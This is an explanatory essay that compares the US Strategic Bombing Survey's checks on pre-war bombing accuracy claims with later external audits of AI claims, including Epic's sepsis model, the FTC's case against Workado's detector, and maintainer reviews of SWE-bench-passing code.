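# The US Strategic Bombing Survey and the retrospective checking of AI capability claims

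## What was claimed for bombing, and how the Survey was set up

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (the Survey) was an official American inquiry into what Allied bombing had done to Germany and Japan during the Second World War. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, founded it on 3 November 1944, while the bombing of Germany was still under way. Its staff inspected wrecked factories, read captured production records and questioned the people who had run both war economies, and by 1947 they had published more than 300 reports. In its summary of the European war, the Survey (1945) called Allied air power decisive in Western Europe and reported that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

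Both findings relate to promises that airmen and manufacturers had made before the war. A capability claim is a statement, which may prove true or false, about what a weapon or an AI system can do or what effect its use will have. A retrospective audit checks that claim against what happened after people used the system. For example, an auditor could check the claim "This bombsight can put a bomb into a 15-foot square" by plotting from photographs where the bombs fell. If a software company claimed that its coding assistant halves the time programmers need to fix a fault, an auditor could go to firms that had used the assistant for a year and compare repair times with and without it.

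Bombers and AI systems are alike in a few ways. The maker tests the machine under favorable conditions, the buyer has to commit money before anyone knows how it performs in use, and the result that matters (a war won, a firm's output raised) lies several steps beyond what the machine itself does. The comparison is limited, however, because bombers faced an enemy who shot at them and repaired the damage, and the campaign ended, so investigators could study it as a whole. AI developers keep replacing their systems, and the companies that sell them often hold the records an auditor would need.

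### The pickle barrel

A bombsight tells a crew when to release a bomb. The bomb keeps moving forward as it falls, so the crew has to release it well short of the target. The National Museum of the USAF's *Bombing as a Technical Problem* describes three problems that bombsight designers had to solve. First, no bombardier (the crew member who aimed) could do the necessary calculations in combat, because they involved airspeed, gravity, air resistance and wind. Second, he needed a telescope to see a small target from high altitude, and turbulence threw an ordinary telescope off its aim. Third, he had to make fine corrections to the aircraft's course in the last moments, and calling them out to the pilot over the intercom worked badly.

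The best-known American answer was the Norden bombsight. Carl Norden, a Dutch engineer, first built it for the Navy, and the Army Air Corps acquired its first in 1932. The bombardier entered wind direction, airspeed and altitude, and a mechanical computer calculated the drift and the correct aiming point, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*. A gyroscope kept the telescope steady, and a link to the autopilot let the bombardier use the sight to fly the aircraft to the release point.

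Even a perfect bombsight would miss if the crew gave it the wrong speed or height. *Daylight Precision Bombing* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) gives the historian Stephen McFarland's example of a B-17 flying at 160 miles per hour at 23,000 feet. It releases its bomb 8,875 feet before the target, and the bomb falls for 38 seconds. If the crew has the speed wrong by two miles per hour and the height wrong by 25 feet, the bomb lands 115 feet off target. Nearly all of that comes from the speed error, which adds about three feet for every second of the fall.

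The public heard little of this. In 1939 a journalist wrote that the Norden sight could drop a bomb into a pickle barrel from 18,000 feet, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Bombing as a Manpower Problem*. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's sea systems command, the Navy had sent the engineer Theodore Barth to work with the difficult and reclusive Norden in the 1920s, and Barth had gone on to become president of the Norden company and its chief promoter. In 1940 he said the sight could hit the barrel from 20,000 feet, according to the Norwalk Historical Society's *A Legendary Military Secret*. After the sight became public knowledge in 1942, the company hired Madison Square Garden for a staff party. Between circus acts, someone dropped a wooden bomb into a barrel and a pickle popped out.

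Nobody knows who coined the phrase. Air & Space Forces Magazine says it may have been Barth, while the Survey's directors traced it to the Air Corps's practice ranges, where a small number of highly trained crews had bombed with great precision before the war. The two accounts are compatible, and the second suggests that the boast began with real results, achieved in good conditions against a marked target.

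In 1940 Barth also made a more exact claim, that a 15-foot square was not "a very difficult target to hit" from 30,000 feet with his company's new M-4 sight connected to an autopilot. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb takes about 43 seconds to fall that far. To hit the square, it could land no more than seven and a half feet long or short of the centre, so the crew would need the aircraft's speed right to within about 0.12 miles per hour, even if there were no other errors.

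Barth's claim is easier to audit than most advertising because he specified the target's size, the height and the equipment. But he didn't say how often the bomb would hit, and he didn't mention cloud, enemy fire or who would aim. His claim could therefore be accurate for one good day on the range but badly wrong about bombing in a war.

### The vital links

The bigger claim was about what accurate bombing would achieve. It came from the Air Corps Tactical School, which trained the Army's air officers and was based at Maxwell Field in Alabama from 1931. The Italian general Giulio Douhet had written in 1921 that a fleet of bombers could break a nation's will by attacking its cities, and General William Mitchell had told Congress in 1926 that air forces would fly over an enemy's armies and go straight to its "vital centers." Neither man explained in useful detail which targets to hit, and the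 School's instructors tried to work that out.

Haywood Hansell, who taught at the school in the 1930s, summarised its doctrine as five premises in *Integrating Strategy, Air Doctrines, and War Plans*, published in 1986. In his summary, a modern state depends on large industrial systems, both to arm its forces and to keep its population alive. Those systems contain critical points whose loss will break them down, and bombers can hit these points with "adequate accuracy". Massed bombers can get through the defences without unacceptable losses. Destroying well-chosen targets can fatally weaken the enemy and bring "victory through air power". If the enemy still holds out, the air force may attack cities as a last resort, preferably by making them unliveable and forcing people to leave. Hansell may have tidied the doctrine in hindsight, but surviving lectures from 1938 to 1940 contain much the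 same reasoning.

Later writers call this the industrial web theory. The instructors supported it with stories from American industry. *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey and Air Force Doctrine* (McMullen, 2001) takes one from the school's lectures, in which a strike at a single maker of door latches stopped car production across the United States. In another, a flood halted the supply of a spring used in fitting propellers and held up the aircraft industry. The instructors reasoned that bombs could do the same. They also believed that war made an economy more fragile. *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School* (West, 1999) quotes a 1939 lecture in which Major Muir Fairchild pointed to the shortages, rising prices, rail congestion and labour unrest that the First World War had brought to America. The instructors expected bombing, added to that strain, to bring an economy to a halt.

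The War Department forbade the school to study foreign countries as targets, so the instructors used the United States as their model. They ranked electric power first, followed by transport, fuel, food distribution and steel. One lecturer told his class that 17 bombs "on the right spots" would cut off practically all of the New York metropolitan area's electricity, and he added an eighteenth for a small transit plant. He said three squadrons could do this if they bombed with perfect accuracy. He invited the students to add their own allowance for misses, but said the force would still not be large and the city would be without power for many months.

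The New York lecture shows how the grand claim depended on the modest one. Seventeen was the number of bombs that had to land on the right spots in the electricity grid. The number of aircraft needed to achieve that depends on aim, and can grow very large if the aim is poor. Either claim can also fail without the other, so an audit has to test each on its own evidence. Bombers might hit every power station on the list and find that the enemy carries on with spare capacity, or they might miss most of their targets and still wreck an economy by sheer weight of bombs.

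The school's staff allowed for bombs that missed. Hansell recalled that they drew up probability tables from peacetime daylight practice and used them to decide how many bombers a target needed. The theory was weaker on how hitting those targets would defeat an enemy. *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (Gentile 2001) observes that the airmen gave only a loose account of how damage to industry would make the will to fight collapse, and concentrated on the targets, which they could count. Fairchild himself thought the school's economic analysis somewhat "amateurish" and said that choosing targets was work for economists, statisticians and technical experts.

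In the summer of 1941, President Roosevelt asked the armed services what the country would have to produce to defeat its likely enemies. Four former instructors, including Hansell, wrote the air forces' answer in nine days. Their plan, AWPD-1, applied the theory to the German war economy and listed 154 targets: 50 power plants and switching stations, 47 points in the transport network, 27 synthetic oil plants, and 30 factories that supplied the German air force with aircraft and light metals. They expected the campaign to take six months once American industry had delivered the full force of bombers. They wrote that it might make an invasion of Europe unnecessary, and would at least weaken Germany enough for an invasion to succeed.

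That last hedge makes the claim hard to check. The Allies had always planned to invade, and they did so in June 1944, so Germany's defeat fits the cautious part of the forecast but doesn't show what bombing alone would have done.

### Precision and area bombing

The Americans and the British used different bombing methods. Precision bombing targets a particular plant or installation, and area bombing targets a whole city or district. The Royal Air Force had tried precision bombing and given it up. In 1940 it attacked German industrial targets by day and lost too many aircraft. It then attacked oil, aluminium and aircraft plants at night but could not find them often enough. From 1942 it sent very large forces against cities, beginning with a thousand-bomber raid on Cologne on the night of 30 May. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, was the leading advocate of this campaign against German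 towns and their workers.

American commanders chose to fly by day because a bombardier has to see a small target to hit it. Instructors at the Tactical School had objected to bombing cities because they found killing civilians repugnant and also thought it inefficient, since people can scatter, shelter or leave, while a power station cannot. The Americans differed from the British more in their intentions than in their results. Bombers flying in formation dropped their loads in a pattern much wider than a factory, so bombs also fell on whatever stood nearby. Over Japan the Americans largely abandoned the distinction, and on the night of 9 March 1945 they burned about a quarter of Tokyo and killed some 84,000 people.

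### The Survey's people and methods

Commanders had trouble telling whether the bombing was working. Gentile points out that an infantry officer can judge an attack by the ground he has taken and the state of the opposing unit. An airman saw smoke from four miles up, and even a good photograph of a ruined roof showed him little about whether the machines beneath it still ran, and nothing about whether the German army would be short of tanks six months later. Judging those effects required people who understood factories and economies, most of whom were civilians.

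The air forces also wanted an authoritative account for use after the war, and senior airmen helped decide which questions it would cover. In September 1944 Roosevelt requested "an impartial and expert study" of the air attack on Germany, to help with the bombing of Japan and with post-war planning. The Army had made a smaller study of this kind in 1919, when it sent teams to more than 140 bombed towns. Stimson set up a far larger survey, with places for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men.

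The Survey's chairman, Franklin D'Olier, ran the Prudential insurance company. The other directors included Henry Alexander of the bank J.P. Morgan, the lawyer George Ball, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the social psychologist Rensis Likert and Paul Nitze, a Wall Street financier already working in Washington. *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reports that the officer who organised the Survey told Nitze he was looking for people who knew nothing about air power. This was a reasonable way to exclude people whose reputations depended on what the Survey found, but it also meant that the directors had to learn what bombing involved from the airmen whose work they were judging.

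D'Olier opened a headquarters in London on 7 November 1944. The directors oversaw 11 research divisions, each with its own subject, such as aircraft, oil, transport, physical damage or morale, according to the Truman Library's *Records of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey [USSBS] (Record Group 243)*. From the spring of 1945, field teams moved into Germany close behind the Allied armies, because records left for even a few weeks might be burned or lost. At a factory they would find the production managers, photograph the damage and go through the accounts. Nitze searched the Army's personnel files for German speakers with doctorates and sent them to places such as Schweinfurt, the centre of the ball-bearing industry. He wanted to know how long it took for the loss of a factory to cause a shortage at the front, which the economists called depth, and how much loss an industry could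 absorb before output fell, which they called cushion.

German officials had hidden many of the papers. The teams found them in bank vaults, private houses, barns and caves, once in a hen house and twice in coffins. Four of the Survey's people died in the work. The richest source was Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, whom Nitze, Galbraith, Ball and others questioned for ten days in Glücksburg Castle. He told them where his records were and gave them the key and combination to a safe in Munich that held his reports to Hitler. The teams could not inspect targets in territory that the Soviet army held. This left a large gap in the Survey, which covers the west and south of Germany more fully than the rest.

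On 15 August 1945 President Truman asked D'Olier to do the same for Japan, including the effects of the two atomic bombs. The staff reached Tokyo in early September, most had left by the end of the year, and the office closed on 1 April 1946. Gentile counts over 330 reports and annexes from the two theatres. The catalogue in ibiblio's *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports* lists reports on single targets, such as the Renault plant in Paris and a railway viaduct at Bielefeld, as well as general studies of bombing accuracy, the German war economy and civilian morale.

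### The kinds of evidence

The Survey's staff used four kinds of evidence, and people who check AI claims use versions of all four. The first is measured accuracy, which compares where bombs fell with where crews aimed, or an AI system's answers with the correct ones on cases its developer did not pick. The second is records of output, such as tanks built, trains run, tasks finished or people employed, which show what happened to the thing that bombing or AI was supposed to change. The third is testimony from people who were there, such as a German minister or a programmer, who can explain what the records leave out but may be mistaken or have reasons to distort the truth. The fourth is counterfactual judgement, an estimate of what would have happened without the bombing or the AI system. The investigators needed it whenever they attributed a fall in production to air attack, because so much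 else was going wrong in Germany at the same time.

The Survey could not use a fifth kind of evidence, the controlled trial, in which the investigator chooses at random who gets the treatment and who doesn't, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start. No air force would have chosen at random which German cities to spare. An employer can run such a trial of an AI tool by choosing at random which staff get it this month and which get it next month.

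## Bombing accuracy on the practice range, in the plans and in combat

The simplest measure of a crew's accuracy is how far its bombs land from the aiming point, the spot on the ground the crew was trying to hit. Analysts summarize many of these distances with the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aiming point within which half the bombs fall.

In everyday practice in 1940, the average Air Corps bombardier had a circular error of 400 feet from a height of 15,000 feet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The best crews did better, usually against huge bull's-eyes painted on the ground. Barth of the Norden company thought it not very difficult to hit a 15-foot square from 30,000 feet. With a CEP of 400 feet, the 1940 average from half that height, a bomb has about one chance in 3,200 of hitting a square that size.

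### The planners' figures

The officers who planned the air war did not rely on the publicity about bombing accuracy. In AWPD-1 they estimated that a heavy bomber at 20,000 feet had a 1.2% chance of hitting a target 100 feet square, and that they would need about 220 bombers for a 90% chance of destroying it. Both figures are reasonable. A single bomb with the 400-foot error of 1940 has a 1.4% chance of hitting such a square, and 220 attempts at 1.2% each give a 93% chance of at least one hit.

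An auditor therefore has to state whose claim is being tested. Barth's square had less than a fortieth of the area of the planners' square, and any real bombing campaign would have looked like a failure if judged against it. The planners' estimates are a fairer standard because the planners used them to decide how large an air force to request.

By 1942 the planners had some combat results. The accuracy annex to their second plan, *A.W.P.D.-42 Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, drew on the first American daylight raids over occupied Europe, all flown by the 97th Bombardment Group. Average errors on those raids, flown at 20,000 to 24,000 feet, ranged from 390 to 2,890 feet. The planners weighed the "obviously wild shots" against the bombs that landed close, and settled on an average of 1,000 feet, about one and a half times the error in target practice. Their diagrams put half the bombs inside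 the 1,000-foot circle, so the planners were treating this average as a CEP.

The planners had reasons to think the estimate was cautious. They considered the 97th poorly trained and expected later groups to do better. They also sized each force to have a 90% chance of getting the hits they wanted in a single mission, then added 15% to allow for aircraft that would be shot down or fail to find the target. For the power station at Goldenberg, they planned on 1,728 bombs and expected 19 to hit the turbine house and 70 to hit the boiler houses.

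But the planners acknowledged that one group's first raids were a small sample. They also assumed good weather. A companion annex, *A.W.P.D.-42 Rates of Operation, and Weather*, counted the days per month suitable for high-level bombing over Germany, and one of its conditions was an unlimited ceiling over the target. The planners' 1,000 feet was an estimate for days when the bombardier could see the target.

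### The Survey's 20%

The air forces conventionally defined the "target area" as a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet around the aiming point. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reported that, on average over the whole war, about 20% of bombs fell within this circle. The share peaked at 70% in February 1945. Planners in 1942 had expected 50%.

The Survey's directors blamed the conditions over Europe. Cloud, fog, smoke screens and industrial haze hid the targets. Anti-aircraft fire made commanders keep the time over the target as short as they could. German fighters forced the bombers to stay in formation for defence, which left them little room to manoeuvre. After the war began, the air forces also had much less time to train each crew.

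The Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from England, explained in a 1943 analysis that its aircraft could not safely attack a target one at a time. The passage, quoted in the forum thread *Aerial Bombing Question*, gives the basic unit of attack as a group of up to 21 aircraft. Colonel Curtis LeMay, who commanded one such group, chose his best bombardiers to lead and had every other aircraft in the formation release its bombs when the leader did. This put the most skilled men in charge of the aim, but if the leader was wrong, the whole formation missed.

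Westgate's (1998) study of the 306th Bomb Group, *The Reich Wreckers*, shows how hurried the training could be. The group began in 1942 with four aircraft, none of them the B-17s it would fly in combat. It was so short of instructors that it used pilots with only six hours in a B-17. Its first commander, Colonel Charles Overacker, complained that crews arrived from the United States poorly trained and that England lacked the clear weather and bombing ranges needed to finish training them. His superiors removed him, partly because of these complaints, and the Army Air Forces later adopted his proposal to do most of the training in America.

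Accuracy also fell with height. *B-29 high altitude accuracy*, an aviation forum discussion, quotes an Eighth Air Force report on the last four months of 1944. In good visibility, B-17s put 67% of their bombs within 1,000 feet when they attacked from below 12,000 feet, 45% from about 18,000 to 21,000 feet, and 32% from above 24,000 feet.

These explanations don't involve a defect in the bombsight, so the Norden company could have accepted them all and still maintained that its product worked as built. The Survey's figure measures what sight, crew, aircraft and tactics together achieved against an enemy in European weather, which is what a commander needed to know.

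Bombs landing within 1,000 feet are easy to count, but the count is only a proxy for the damage they did. A 500-pound bomb, the standard size for precision missions after 1943, had a lethal radius of 60 to 90 feet. A bomb that fell at random inside the 1,000-foot circle had less than a 1% chance of landing within 90 feet of any particular machine.

### What a 20% share implies

Some arithmetic shows what the shortfall meant for the plan. Suppose that misses follow a circular normal curve. This means that errors along the line of flight and errors to either side each follow the familiar bell curve, with the same spread and no bias in any direction. The share of bombs that fall within a radius r of the aiming point is then

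1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

The formula gives one half when r equals the CEP, as it should, and 94% when r is twice the CEP. The Survey's figure corresponds to a share of 0.20 at an r of 1,000 feet. For the formula to match it, 2^(−(1,000/CEP)²) must equal 0.80, so (1,000/CEP)² is 0.322 and the CEP is about 1,760 feet.

The planners had assumed an error of 1,000 feet. An error 1.76 times as large spreads the same bombs over 3.1 times the area (1.76 squared), so a small target at the aiming point gets about a third of the hits. To get the planned number of hits, the air force would need about 3.1 times as many bombs. At Goldenberg, the 19 expected hits on the turbine house would fall to about six.

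The table applies the formula to a target 100 feet square.

| Setting | CEP | Share within 1,000 feet | Chance that one bomb hits the square | Bombs for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in 1940, from 15,000 feet | 400 feet | 99% | 1.4% | about 170 |
| AWPD-42's estimate for combat | 1,000 feet | 50% | 0.22% | about 1,040 |
| Combat, from the Survey's 20% | 1,760 feet | 20% | 0.07% | about 3,240 |

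A commander who sent the 1,040 bombs in the middle row, expecting a 90% chance of a hit, would have had about a 52% chance. This calculation treats each bomb as independent, but bombs from one formation tended to miss together, so the true chance was probably lower.

Real misses did not follow the curve closely. For the first quarter of 1943, Westgate reports that 18% of the Eighth Air Force's bombs landed within 1,000 feet and 36% within 2,000 feet. A circular normal curve that fits the 18% would put 55% within 2,000 feet. More bombs fell far from the target than the curve predicts, as would happen if some formations lost the target in cloud or bombed the wrong place. The factor of 3.1 is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the shortfall.

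### Why the published figures disagree

Published figures for the share of bombs that fell within 1,000 feet range from about 6% to 70%. For example, *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis*, a veteran's article about the analysts who worked on bombing accuracy, gives less than 15% for October 1942 and more than 60% for October 1944.

| Share within 1,000 feet | Period | Bombs counted | Source |
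|---|---|---|---|
| just under 6% | September to December 1944 | Eighth Air Force, all weather | *B-29 high altitude accuracy* |
| 16% | 1943 | Eighth Air Force | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| about 20% | whole war | aimed at precision targets | United States Strategic Bombing Survey |
| 31.8% | whole war | Eighth Air Force, probably in clear weather | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 59% | April 1945 | Eighth Air Force, aimed by eye | Westgate |
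| 70% | February 1945 | the best month | United States Strategic Bombing Survey |

Part of the spread is due to real improvement. The Eighth Air Force's share rose from about 12% in May 1943 to 40% in the first half of 1944. By 1945 its crews had better leaders, long-range fighters to protect them and fewer German fighters to face, and they often bombed from lower altitudes.

Weather explains more of it. From late 1943 some bombers carried H2X, a radar that showed a rough picture of the ground through cloud. Westgate cites the Survey's finding that bombing in good visibility put 150 times as many bombs within 1,000 feet as H2X did. According to the Eighth Air Force figures quoted on the aviation forum, only 0.2% of bombs aimed by radar through heavy cloud fell that close, which implies a CEP of about three and a half miles. Commanders used radar anyway, because otherwise the bombers would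 have stayed on the ground for much of the winter. Radar let them drop another 195,000 tons of bombs, and radar missions were much safer for the crews.

In the last four months of 1944, the Eighth Air Force dropped 35% of its bombs by radar through heavy cloud. One forum contributor weighted the share of bombs that fell within 1,000 feet in each kind of weather by the tonnage dropped, and got an overall figure of just under 6%. The 7% figure that also circulates probably comes from a similar calculation. The veteran's 60% for October 1944, which falls in the same period, is about ten times as high, so it can only describe bombing in good conditions. The same must be true of the Survey's 70% for February 1945, unless the weather over Germany was unusually clear that month.

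The remaining differences come from which bombs or missions the analyst counts in the denominator. According to the same forum discussion, the Eighth Air Force's accuracy reports left out "mission failures", in which no bomb came within a set distance of the aiming point, and bombs dropped on targets of opportunity, which crews chose in flight. In another forum thread, kerrd5's *Report on Bombing Accuracy, Eighth Air Force* (2010), a reader of a similar report says the analysts also excluded bombs that fell outside the expected normal distribution. If so, they removed the misses that would have shown that the normal distribution did not fit.

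Two statistics that writers often quote together seem to conflict. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports an average error of 1,200 feet for 1943 and says this means that 16% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet. By the formula, a CEP of 1,200 feet would put 38% of bombs within that distance, and a share of 16% implies a CEP of about 2,000 feet. The most likely explanation is that the average error excludes the worst misses and the 16% includes them. Official sources also conflict. For January 1944, Westgate found an accuracy figure of 35% in the Eighth Air Force's statistical summary and 50% in the Survey's accuracy report.

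The Survey's Military Analysis Division published that report in 1947, and The Online Books Page lists it as *Bombing accuracy: USAAF heavy and medium bombers in the ETO* (the European theatre of operations). The contributor calculated the 6% from its last table, which covers about 159,000 tons of bombs dropped in late 1944 but gives no overall figure for accuracy. By his account the report excludes three raids in support of ground troops. About 11% of the bombs in the table were dropped on targets other than the assigned one. Leaving them out raises his result only to slightly more than 6%, so in those months the weather mattered far more than this exclusion. The Survey's summary report gives the 20% but doesn't indicate whether it counts failed missions.

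Missing records can distort a result as badly as deliberate exclusions. The 306th Bomb Group flew 83 missions between February and June 1944, but its unit histories give bombing results for only 35 of them. Of those, 30 were good or excellent, a success rate of 86%. At least 24 of the 48 missions with no result were radar missions, on which accuracy was extremely low. The 86% therefore reflects a selection effect, meaning that the missions measured differed from those left out. The 30 known successes are 36% of all the missions flown.

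The planners of 1942 estimated bombing accuracy in clear weather fairly well. In late 1944, B-17s bombing in good visibility from roughly the height the planners had assumed put 45% of their bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. That implies a CEP of about 1,080 feet, very close to the planners' estimate of 1,000 feet. However, the count leaves out failed missions, and the crews had needed two years to reach that standard. The estimate was a poor guide to the whole campaign because commanders dropped so many bombs through cloud.

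A CEP of 1,760 feet may therefore not describe any actual raid. Suppose that 40% of the bombs fell with the planners' CEP of 1,000 feet and the other 60% were aimed by radar through heavy cloud. The overall share within 1,000 feet would still be about 20%, but the CEP for all the bombs together would be nearly two miles. A small target would need about 2.5 times as many bombs as planned, rather than 3.1 times.

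### The Butt Report

The British had checked their own bombing four years before the Survey reported, while they could still act on the result. At the start of the war, RAF Bomber Command relied solely on its crews' reports of whether they had found the target. By 1941 it was fitting bombers with cameras that took a photograph when the bombs were released. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat, to compare 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims. Butt's report circulated on 18 August 1941.

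The Butt Report covered night raids in June and July. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. This was a very lenient test, since a circle with a radius of five miles has about 700 times the area of the Americans' 1,000-foot circle. Butt pointed out that his figures covered only aircraft recorded as attacking, and that the proportion of all aircraft sent out was lower still.

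Butt's breakdown of the results by place and moonlight was useful to the RAF because it pointed to navigation in the dark as the main problem. Better bombsights would not have helped crews who were five miles from the target.

Senior RAF officers disputed his statistics and commissioned their own study. It used the damage that German bombs had done to British cities to calculate that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, argued that such a force could win the war in six months. When Churchill expressed doubts, the Air Staff made the weaker claim that bombing would at least weaken Germany enough for a British army to return to Europe. AWPD-1 had hedged its forecast in much the same way that summer.

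The RAF improved its navigation by introducing radio aids such as Gee and Oboe and forming a Pathfinder Force to find and mark targets for the other crews. But it also turned to area bombing, which the Air Ministry ordered in February 1942. The next month Cherwell circulated a paper arguing that attacks on housing could make up for the RAF's inability to hit anything smaller. From 1942 to the end of the war, 56% of Bomber Command's sorties were against cities.

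## AI accuracy in developers' tests and in use

Butt checked bomber crews' reports against photographs of where they had been. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is external validation, in which outsiders test the system on cases its developer did not use. They need cases with known answers, and they have to decide what counts as a right answer. Many disputes over AI accuracy are disagreements about that decision.

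### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell that sepsis has begun. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

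Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and only about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. Doctors had often begun treatment without the model's help, so it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time,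 or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Much of the gap comes from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A score that rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics will fit Epic's definition of sepsis very well, but it gives the doctor no new information. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

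Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe a similar dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica found racial disparities in how often it wrongly labelled people high risk. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk regardless of race. Both analyses used the same data, and both could be correct. If an auditor doesn't settle the definition of fairness first, the developer may be able to dismiss the result.

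Epic also objected to the alert threshold. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. That is a fair reply to the complaint about too many alerts, but a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of the cases. Changing the threshold also wouldn't affect the AUROC of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold.

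Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

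In 2022 Epic released a second version, which addressed several of the criticisms and which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, which a randomised trial could test.

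By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. The 2021 result is out of date for Epic's current product, but organisations using the first version still have reason to take it seriously.

### Workado's 98%

From at least November 2022 until June 2024, a company now called Workado advertised a detector that it said could tell with about 98% accuracy whether a person or an AI program had written a text. It aimed the detector mainly at marketers, students and other writers, and from September 2023 it sold unlimited use for $49 a month. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, investigated, and its 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traced the 98% figure to its source.

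Students in Norway, not Workado, built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. On non-academic text, which is what most of Workado's customers submitted, the model's best accuracy was 74.5% on a mix of human and AI writing, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Like the Air Corps's scores over painted bull's-eyes, the 98.3% was a real result from conditions that users would seldom meet. The FTC could show this without running a test because the students had published all their results.

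The FTC then made a smaller error of the same kind. Its press release gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content and called the product "no better than a coin toss". But the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) correctly states that the 53% covers only AI-written texts. If the students' non-academic test was half human and half AI text, and the 74.5% and the 53.2% both come from that test, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human-written texts as AI, whereas a coin toss would flag half of them.

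Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The final order, which the FTC approved 3-0, bars the company from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence.

### Code that passes its tests

Companies that sell coding assistants often quote scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. The AI system proposes a change to the code, called a pull request or PR, and automated tests check whether the program then works as it should. In a real project, a maintainer also has to approve the change and merge it into the main code.

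*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions, which METR estimated by including changes written by people. The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem, according to daily.dev's summary of the same name.

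METR's researchers caution against reading this as a fixed limit on what the systems can do. The AI systems had no chance to respond to comments and try again, as a human programmer does when a change is refused. The systems also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the result may overstate the gap for current models.

A newer but narrower check found a much smaller gap. For *SecProbe* (2026), an expert examined 100 AI-written security fixes that had passed their tests and judged eight incomplete. The expert assessed whether each fix closed the security hole, while METR's maintainers decided whether they wanted the code in their project, and a fix can easily close the hole but still be unwanted.

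Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect measure of quality because maintainers sometimes refuse good code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists refusals made because the change broke a project's AI policy, the maintainer objected to AI on principle, or the code looked AI-generated. In most of the cases studied, the maintainer closed the request without comment.

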